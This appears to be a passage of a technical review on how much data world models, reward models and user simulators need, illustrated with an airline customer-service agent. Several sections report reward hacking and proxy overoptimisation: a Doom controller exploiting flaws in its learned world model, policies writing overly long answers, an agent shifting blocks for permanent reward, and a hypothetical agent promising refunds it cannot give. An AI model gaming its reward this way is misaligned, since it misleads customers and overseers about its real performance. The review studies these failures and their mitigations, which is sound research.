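The wording of the question raters are asked matters. A rater asked which rollout did the task better may well choose one that reaches the end of a maze by passing through a wall, and that label reinforces the model's mistake.

The experiments used no human raters. A program compared each prediction with the true next state and always preferred the closer one. On four puzzle games, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 ordinary transitions and another on 1 million comparisons, and measured how far the predicted boards were from the true ones:

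| Game | 1,000 transitions | 1 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Sliding tiles, 5 × 5 | 0.662 | 0.011 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0.0198 | 0.0181 |
| 2048 (merging numbers) | 1.206 | 1.202 |

The researchers conclude that learning from comparisons takes about 1 million labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 transitions. This equivalence is rough. On the tile puzzle, the million comparisons did about 60 times better than the 1,000 transitions, so fewer comparisons would presumably have been enough to match them.

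Comparisons are so much less efficient because each has only two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, whereas a transition shows the entire next state. A 5 × 5 tile puzzle has about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ arrangements, so one observed board carries about 84 bits for a model that has learned nothing yet. The gap is similar for customers. At a perplexity of 7, a real reply of ten tokens carries about 28 bits, while a judgement about which of two invented replies is more realistic carries at most one, and often less because both may be wrong in similar ways.

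### Repairing a model with 1,600 labels

A pretrained model needs far fewer labels because most of its predictions are already right. The RENEW method trains three networks and requests labels mainly for situations where their predictions disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained each network on 500 maze transitions and then added 1,600 labels. In a 10 × 10 maze, the share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the same number of labels went to randomly chosen situations. In a 20 × 20 maze, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with targeted labels and to 93.2% with random ones.

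Training on labels for randomly chosen situations can make a model worse. In Sokoban, 100,000 such labels raised the pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while targeted labels lowered it to 0.026. But on two control tasks with continuous states, random questions gave lower error than targeted ones when each question compared just two predictions, possibly because disagreement between networks predicts their errors less well there.

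The researchers measured only predictions, so we don't know whether a policy trained in the repaired model performs better. They also didn't test how many extra transitions would have repaired the model equally well. If an airline can observe more real conversations cheaply, it should probably do that before paying people to compare imagined ones.

Human raters would also find customers harder to judge than mazes. Almost anyone can see that a figure has walked through a wall, but both "ok, go ahead" and "no thanks" are realistic replies to a change fee. For a single step, the formula above simplifies to

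$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the dynamics model gives to the two replies. Suppose 60% of customers pay, and every rater therefore calls payment the more realistic reply. Training then pushes the model's probability of a refusal towards zero, the same error that the similarity and Turing rewards encourage. The model would learn the right rate only if raters picked the refusal 40% of the time.

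### World models at larger scale

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, a larger-scale study, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) also fitted power laws to the pretraining of agents and world models, much as earlier researchers had done for language models. These curves help developers decide how to split computing power between a larger network and more data.

A falling prediction error doesn't show that a model has learned the rules of its environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, who found that video models trained at scale failed to extract general physical rules and instead generalised from similar cases. If customer models behave the same way, training them on more conversations will improve their predictions mainly for situations like those already in the log.

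### How preference models improve with data

For human judgements, one early curve comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained reward models of different sizes on people's comparisons of how helpful two replies were, and found that accuracy on such comparisons roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

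where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, ten times as many comparisons add 3.5 percentage points and ten times as many parameters add 1.6. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons gets 72% right, where guessing would get 50%. To reach 80% through data alone, it would need about 200 times as many comparisons, or 16 million, if the formula held that far.

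This result may not hold elsewhere. On a second dataset, in which people compared summaries, the models' behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million parameters and a few billion, and the researchers found it hard to state a simple rule.

Sixteen million comparisons would be very expensive to commission, but websites already collect votes. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on 12 other datasets.

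The effect of more data depended on what the test measured. On three tests of spotting answers that look good but contain errors or miss the question, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data for every model size. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of people's or AI judges' subjective preferences, no model size clearly improved.

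The subjective tests are closest to what the airline wants to predict. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that some of these tests favour a particular style, such as longer answers, while the models became more neutral about style as they grew. Another possible reason is that StackExchange voters and the people who made the tests want different things, and more votes can't change that.

Training the models on votes before fine-tuning them on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 ordinary preference comparisons still improved many results by more than 5%. The gains were largest when comparisons were scarce, and some exceeded 10%. An airline with only a few thousand rated conversations could therefore start from a general preference model and fine-tune it on those ratings to capture what is particular to its customers.

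### Variety and noise

Models trained on the same number of labels can differ widely in accuracy, depending on where the labels come from. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. On RMB, a general test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the StackExchange version scored 76.7, the Quora version 66.1 and the Reddit version 59.5. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 75.0, so the range of topics mattered less than the choice of forum.

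Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared two ways of adding training data for reward models, using a pool of 11,000 mathematics questions. They either kept all the questions and added solutions to each, or kept 40 solutions per question and added questions. For example, 11,000 questions with five solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 solutions each both give 55,000 labelled solutions. They tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 4 or 64 answers to each new problem. For datasets of the same size, reward models trained on more questions consistently did better than those trained on more solutions per question, and the gap was wider with 64 answers.

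This fits the good result from the mathematics board, which covers one subject but contains many different questions. It also suggests that an airline should have people rate a few replies in each of many conversations. But the labels in Hou and colleagues' experiment recorded whether a solution was correct. When the labels are human preferences, repeated judgements of one conversation also show how much people disagree.

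Models need more labels when the labels are noisy. If a rater clicks the wrong button 20% of the time, the difference between the two choice rates shrinks to 60% of its true size. Estimating a weak preference equally well then takes about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels. Errors in the test set also limit the measured accuracy. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores only 80%, and a learning curve may look flat even though the model is still improving.

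Real datasets contain such errors. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons from Bai and colleagues. Some entries had two identical replies, an empty reply or a toxic reply marked as the better one. They had GPT-4 judge each pair four times and removed the pairs on which it split two against two. On the cleaned mixed test set, existing reward models scored between 46% and 80%, so at least one did worse than guessing.

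These scores measure agreement with GPT-4 at least as much as agreement with people, because the cleaning replaced the original labels with GPT-4's choices. If GPT-4 tends to choose long replies, the cleaned labels will favor them too. The cleaning also discarded the pairs on which GPT-4 was undecided, including cases where people might really disagree. An airline that wants to model its customers needs those cases.

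### How many real sessions a user simulator needs

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no curve showing how a simulator's fidelity to real users changes with the number of real user sessions in its training data. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), one of the closest studies, trains on a fixed set of 3,200 conversations, so it provides only one point on such a curve. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulator trained for the user's role matched real messages more closely than models prompted to play the user on several measures, including length, typing errors and meaning. That comparison shows the benefit of training over prompting, but it does not show how much additional sessions would improve the simulator.

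In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, real conversations outscored the best simulator, UserLM-2.0, by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on covering the user's task. Without results for different amounts of training data, it is unclear whether more sessions would close these gaps or whether the training method has to change.

An airline could measure how accuracy changes with the amount of data by training the same simulator on, for example, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 sessions and testing each version on customers who appear in none of them. It should vary the number of customers and the number of sessions per customer separately. More customers should improve predictions about the population, while predicting one customer's next reply probably depends more on how many of her own sessions the simulator has been given.

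The table lists amounts of data for which researchers report a result. The measures differ, so comparisons make sense only within a study.

| Task | Type of data | Amount | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state, artificial control task | Exact transitions | 200,000 | Squared error 0.089 (fitted curve) | Timor and colleagues |
| Reward, same task | Exact rewards | 200,000 | Squared error 0.0007 (fitted curve) | Timor and colleagues |
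| Next board in Sokoban | Transitions | 1,000 | Error 0.0198 | Bhamidipaty and colleagues |
| Next board in Sokoban | Comparisons by a program | 1,000,000 | Error 0.0181 | Bhamidipaty and colleagues |
| Repair of a 10 × 10 maze model | Comparisons by a program | 1,600 | 97.2% correct, up from 87.6% | Bhamidipaty and colleagues |
| Which reply people find more helpful | Human comparisons | 80,000 | 72% correct (fitted curve, 100 billion parameters) | Bai and colleagues |
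| Which reply chatbot users prefer | StackExchange votes | 800,000 pairs | 62.8% correct | Wang, Lin and colleagues |
| A user's next message | Real conversations | 384,336 | Perplexity 7.4 | Naous and colleagues |

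## Experiments that optimise against a learned model

A learning curve measures a model's error on held-out cases, which are not selected for high scores. Other experiments optimise against the learned model and track the true reward, which usually comes from a program or a fixed model rather than from people.

### An exploit in a learned video game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a small controller to survive incoming fireballs inside a learned model of a level of the video game Doom. Like Dreamer, the model predicted short codes instead of whole images, and it also predicted whether the player would die.

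*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how the controller learned to extinguish the fireballs inside the model, a tactic the real game doesn't allow. Training inside the model didn't distinguish a good tactic from an error in the dynamics, since both kept the controller alive.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model less predictable by raising its temperature, which controls how randomly it samples the next code. The player now sometimes died for no visible reason. This helped to stop the controller from exploiting the model's flaws, presumably because a trick that depends on one particular prediction no longer works reliably. An agent trained in this harder version did much better in the real game than inside the model, surviving for an average of 1,092 time steps, where 750 counts as solving the game.

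### A gold-standard model in place of people

In the Doom experiment the dynamics were wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when the reward is wrong. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the true reward. The experiment worked as follows:

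1. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same instruction.
2. The gold model marks the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers keep 10% for testing.
3. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these comparisons.
4. The researchers optimise the language model against a proxy, while the gold model scores the results without influencing them.

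The experiments used two optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the starting policy. Rank each answer by its proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, where $u = 0.9$ means that it beats 90% of the starting policy's answers. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n has probability density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over the selected answers. Since the average of $\log u$ for the best of n is $-1/n$,

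$$D_{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this gives $2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$.

Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. The gold score $R$ then followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

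The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve gives:

| Answers, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. Selecting from 16 answers achieves 79% of the best possible gain. Selecting from 60,000 answers instead of 1,000 takes 60 times as much computation and gives a worse result.

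The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$, so its fit there was a real prediction. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formula for this curve probably fails for very small $d$, where it implies an infinite slope.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The relationship between gold score and proxy score looked much more similar across the two methods.

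### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With 90,000 comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, while $\beta$, which governs the decline, fell as the proxy grew.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size barely improved on guessing. Repeated training on the same comparisons didn't replace new ones. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

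Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. An airline should rely on this cautiously, because Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different regret.

The gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. It started from a higher gold score and gained less. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues thought that neither model was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that are.

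A KL penalty didn't improve the best trade-off between gold score and KL divergence. Its effect was like that of stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, the penalty produced a higher proxy score with no measurable gain in gold score. The researchers say this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline on its own. If the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then the average true reward of answers with proxy score $c$ is

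$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If true reward has a variance of 1 and the proxy's error has a variance of 0.25, each extra point of proxy score adds 0.8 points of true reward on average. The proxy overstates the gain, but a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward on average. The gold score in the experiments eventually fell, so this kind of error can't fully explain the results.

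Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers in that data are nearly always better, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

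In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that adjust a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. They measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The curve fit their results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

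### The gold model's own mistakes

In one test, the language model had to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose among its answers:

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

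The proxy scored the tornado answer above the sponge answer, which was a mistake according to the gold score. But the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so the experiment counts a wrong answer as the best of the three. The smooth curves average results over many instructions, and they measure agreement with the gold model, even where the gold model is wrong.

The gold model was also unusually easy to imitate, because its labels were always consistent and it came from the same family of language models as the proxies. Real raters are inconsistent, and they may choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Projects such as AlpacaFarm, which trains systems on simulated preferences and also checks them against human ones, come closer to testing it.

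### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence, they prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

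They assume that the true values of possible answers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to each prompt.

The second term comes from counting the relevant answers in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about other answers, so at best a policy can pick the best relevant answer it has data on. The average maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. With $p = 0.01$ and $m = 2pM$, this limit is $3.26\sigma$ for 10,000 comparisons and $4.45\sigma$ for a million, so 100 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

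The formula can also guide how hard to optimise, and Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. In this example, the budget is 4.6 with 10,000 comparisons, which best-of-n reaches by choosing among about 270 answers. With a million comparisons, the budget is 9.2, which takes about 27,000 answers. An airline couldn't use these figures directly, because it has no obvious way to measure $p$ and the theory doesn't specify constant factors.

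Aouad and colleagues tested how performance depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy achieved when choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. According to the $\sqrt{\log M}$ line, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

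The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, which was not significantly different from the square-root fit. With noisy labels, the logarithm fitted slightly better than the square root. The square root was clearly the better fit only for the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels.

The researchers also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The proxy therefore trained on two prompts for one step with the smallest dataset, and on 1,000 prompts for 500 steps with the largest. Part of the measured effect may come from the wider range of prompts or the longer training.

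The new study supports Gao and colleagues' finding that the gain first grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and adds an approximate rule for data. Its theory also helps to explain the decline. The proof assumes a proxy that scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder may stop helping, but it can't lower the expected true reward. The decline therefore requires a proxy that systematically overrates some answers, as neural networks may do with unfamiliar ones. Like the earlier study, this one used a model as its gold standard. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

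### Training in an environment that a language model simulates

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a project in which a language model stands in for the environment. The researchers gave the model the rules, one example of a completed task and descriptions of the agent's tools. In one demonstration, the agent looked up an airline customer whose record the simulator had not been given, so the simulator made up an email address, date of birth and membership level that fitted the conversation.

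The researchers first trained smaller models to imitate the agent in complete sessions written by GPT-5 and o4-mini. They then trained some of these models further with reinforcement learning, in which o4-mini simulated the environment and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They tested the agents in the real software of τ²-Bench (a revised version of τ-bench) and OfficeBench (which tests office tasks across several applications). The table gives average success rates in per cent.

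| Model and benchmark | Before training | Example sessions only | Simulated sessions | Plus reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-Bench | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Agents trained on tool outputs invented by a simulator became much better at using real tools, but most of the gain came from imitation. The sessions they imitated contained the actions of much stronger models, so copying good behaviour may explain the gain better than the simulator's accuracy does.

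Reinforcement learning tests the simulator more directly, because it trains the agent to maximise the simulated reward. This training added between 1.7 and 7.0 points, so the simulated reward was useful for at least the 64 training steps the researchers ran. The results don't show how much longer the agents could train before their real success rate fell. The airline evidence also still has a gap, because the τ²-Bench test used a real database but had GPT-4.1 play the customer.

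### Short rollouts, ensembles and pessimism

MBPO and DreamerV3 keep their imagined rollouts short, so errors in the dynamics have less time to build up. If the model has a 2% chance of error at each step, about 72% of rollouts are error-free after 16 steps and 13% after 100. But the estimate of the return beyond the last imagined step can still be wrong.

Short rollouts don't fix errors in the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, each rollout was a single answer, and the policy still overoptimised.

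An ensemble can catch some reward errors. The airline could train three reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If the models give a false refund promise 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4, an agent that uses only the first model will favour the promise over an honest answer that scores 1, but an agent that uses the lowest score, 0.3, will favour the honest answer. This is a simple form of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analyse. Like averaging, it doesn't help if all the raters made the same mistake.

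Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation. In one of these, from 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Fresh labels

Another remedy is to stop training at intervals, collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the final gold score is

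$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This adds $\beta d \log k$ compared with a single round, which reduces the decline but doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, which reflects the ordinary noise in each proxy.

The formula is probably too optimistic. Under it, if the airline also trained for longer, each round would climb the same curve again, so four rounds could reach four times the original peak. But real improvements eventually become harder to find. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

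In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with real outcomes instead of human labels. They rewarded a policy using both the task's result and a model's scores for individual steps, and compared a fixed scoring model with one that kept learning from the policy's new attempts. In a text-based game, updating the scoring model raised success from the fixed model's 51.1% to 55.6% on familiar kinds of tasks and from 59.3% to 61.8% on new ones. On computer tasks, the gains were smaller, from 48.3% to 49.6% on familiar kinds and from 19.8% to 20.0% on new ones.

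In coding, the scoring model wrote tests for programs. Updating it raised the share of correct tests on one benchmark from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy's success rate rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%. The policy's gain may have been small because it received the actual result with or without the update. A customer-service agent that depends entirely on predicted ratings has no actual result to offset errors in those predictions.

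The new labels also need a more reliable source than the old ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other may end up with the same blind spots. If the same LLM judge supplies every round of labels and scores confident promises too highly, retraining will reinforce that error.

### Asking people about behaviour that hasn't happened

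Ordinary fresh labels arrive after the policy has already started to exploit the reward model. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed looking for the exploits first. Their method, ReQueST, uses a dynamics model to generate imagined behaviour and asks a person to label it. It chooses each imagined rollout $\tau$ by maximising

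$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the rollout's probability under the dynamics model, and $\lambda$ controls how realistic it has to be. The score $J$ takes four forms in turn. It looks for behaviour on which several reward models disagree, behaviour with a high predicted reward, behaviour with a low predicted reward, and behaviour unlike any labelled so far.

The high-reward questions are meant to catch reward hacking. The false refund promise from the airline example would appear among them, because the reward model gives it a 2. A rater could then mark it as bad before any customer received such a promise.

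Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with programs in place of people. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap during training but near it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that received feedback only on behaviour from the training environment did not learn to recognise any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

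Early in training, the reward model wrongly predicted that positions beyond the goal were better than the goal. The high-reward questions covered those positions, and the simulated user's labels corrected the error.

This task favoured ReQueST in two ways. The researchers wrote the dynamics model themselves, so the agent had no errors in learned dynamics to exploit, and they deliberately changed the starting position between training and testing. When the starting position stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes did worse. ReQueST also beat the simpler methods in a car-racing game with learned dynamics, but only after the researchers required the imagined rollouts to follow the dynamics model, because the rollouts were incomprehensible otherwise.

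Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with real people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a combined 160 hours exploring the arena, producing about 10 million images to train the dynamics model. For the reward model, a contractor spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the dynamics model and drawing curves to show how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from actions that the reward model scored very high or very low.

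In deployment, the ReQueST agent planned 100 steps ahead, carried out the first 50, then planned again from what it actually saw. It ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent acting at random ate one. A standard agent trained with the true reward ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, and all of them were the contractors' own falls.

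In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward. That agent mostly pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and collected hardly any apples. ReQueST's reward came from the learned model, so moving the blocks did not increase it. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task.

The dynamics model's error kept falling with more data, roughly as a power law, while the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 reward curves. The researchers still had to add a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because the contractors had drawn higher rewards for being closer to an apple, and the best policy under their curves alone was to walk up to one and stand there.

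ReQueST works only if people can recognise bad behaviour when they see it and the dynamics model is good enough to show it to them. A rater who reads a conversation generated by the model can tell that the agent has promised a refund it can't give, but not how real customers would react to a waived fee, because the model's training data contained no examples of one.

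## Comparing automatic scores with human scores

Experiments without human raters can't show whether learned scores match people's. To find that out, researchers have people grade finished outputs and compare their grades with those of a reward model or an LLM judge. (A simulated user who rates a conversation it took part in is a separate case.)

### How to measure agreement

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each mark the same 1,000 airline conversations as pass or fail. The person passes 600 and fails 400. The judge passes 540 of the 600 (a true-positive rate of 0.9) and 80 of the 400 (a false-positive rate of 0.2). They agree on 540 passes and 320 fails, or 86% of the conversations.

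Some of that agreement is luck. A judge that passed 62% of conversations at random would still agree with the person on 0.60 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.38 = 52.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.524}{1 - 0.524} = 0.71$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people pass 95% of conversations, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time, but its κ is 0.

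Whether 0.71 is good depends on how well two people agree about the same conversations. If they only reach 0.5, the question may be vague or a matter of taste, and a low figure for the judge is weak evidence that the judge is inaccurate. Researchers therefore compare the judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans.

An automatic judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no better at judging replies. If 70% of customers prefer the first reply in every pair, two randomly chosen customers agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random customer 70% of the time. The judge's agreement rate is higher only because it never picks the less popular reply, and it is still wrong about 30% of customers.

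### From MT-Bench to expert panels

LLM judges became popular after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The answers came from models of very different quality, so many of the choices were easy.

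Researchers now often check a judge against people before using it to label thousands of outputs. Four papers that do this are *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) and *What Users Cannot See* (2026). The table gives κ for one task from each.

| What the raters judged | Person–person | Judge–person | Source |
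|---|---|---|---|
| What a model does with its claim when a user disagrees | 0.54 | 0.52 | *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* |
| Whether a response breaks a given rule | 0.76 | 0.71 | *EUDAIMONIA* |
| Validity of a scientific answer | 0.82–0.91 | 0.82 | *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* |
| Endorsement in emotional-support replies | 0.40 | 0.63–0.65 | *What Users Cannot See* |

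The judges come close to the human figure or exceed it. In the last row, however, the researchers compared each judge with the average of two experts, which removes part of each expert's individual error. They warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts. All four teams were also validating judges for their own use, and they would probably not have reported a judge that disagreed badly with people.

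An LLM judge's measured accuracy can vary greatly with the choice of human reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time (median 83%). One judge scored 83% when agreement with any one expert counted, but 51% when it had to match the majority.

Long, open-ended answers are harder to grade. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) uses 413 management questions that 47 business experts wrote from their own experience. Two experts graded every answer from six leading models, which took more than 4,000 hours in total. When two experts ranked the answers to the same question, their rankings agreed with a Kendall's τ of only 0.34. Rankings based on a checklist of specific requirements agreed better, at 0.43. Agreement between an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and individual experts was higher on both measures, at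 0.47 and 0.51.

The judge's agreement may be higher because it has fewer individual quirks than a single expert, like the judge that always sides with the majority. Arnal and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the judge's more extreme scores, which averaged from 2.72 to 4.54 out of 5 across the six models, compared with 3.04 to 4.14 for the experts. That explanation is less likely because Kendall's τ depends only on order, so stretching the scores can't raise it.

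The judge and the experts put the six models in the same order, but the judge's stretched scores change which models would pass a set mark. With a pass mark of 4, the experts would pass one model and the judge would pass two. With a pass mark of 3, the experts would pass all six and the judge would fail the weakest. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, so others may stretch scores less.

### What the judge can see

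A judge that reads only the conversation can't tell whether the airline's rules allow the refund that the agent promised. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much such missing information matters. On one dataset, three judges looked for errors in texts that models had written from source documents. The researchers scored the judges on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items they flagged and the share of sound items they left alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Access to the documents made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

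Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make a system worse. In one experiment, a model revised its answers after reading reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70%, whereas telling it to revise without any reports raised the share to 87%. The judge doesn't need every document, though. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, so the airline might only need to supply the right paragraph of its refund rules. Kumar and colleagues tested 81 predictions, and only 32 met the targets they had set in advance, so their measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

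### Position, length and own-model preference

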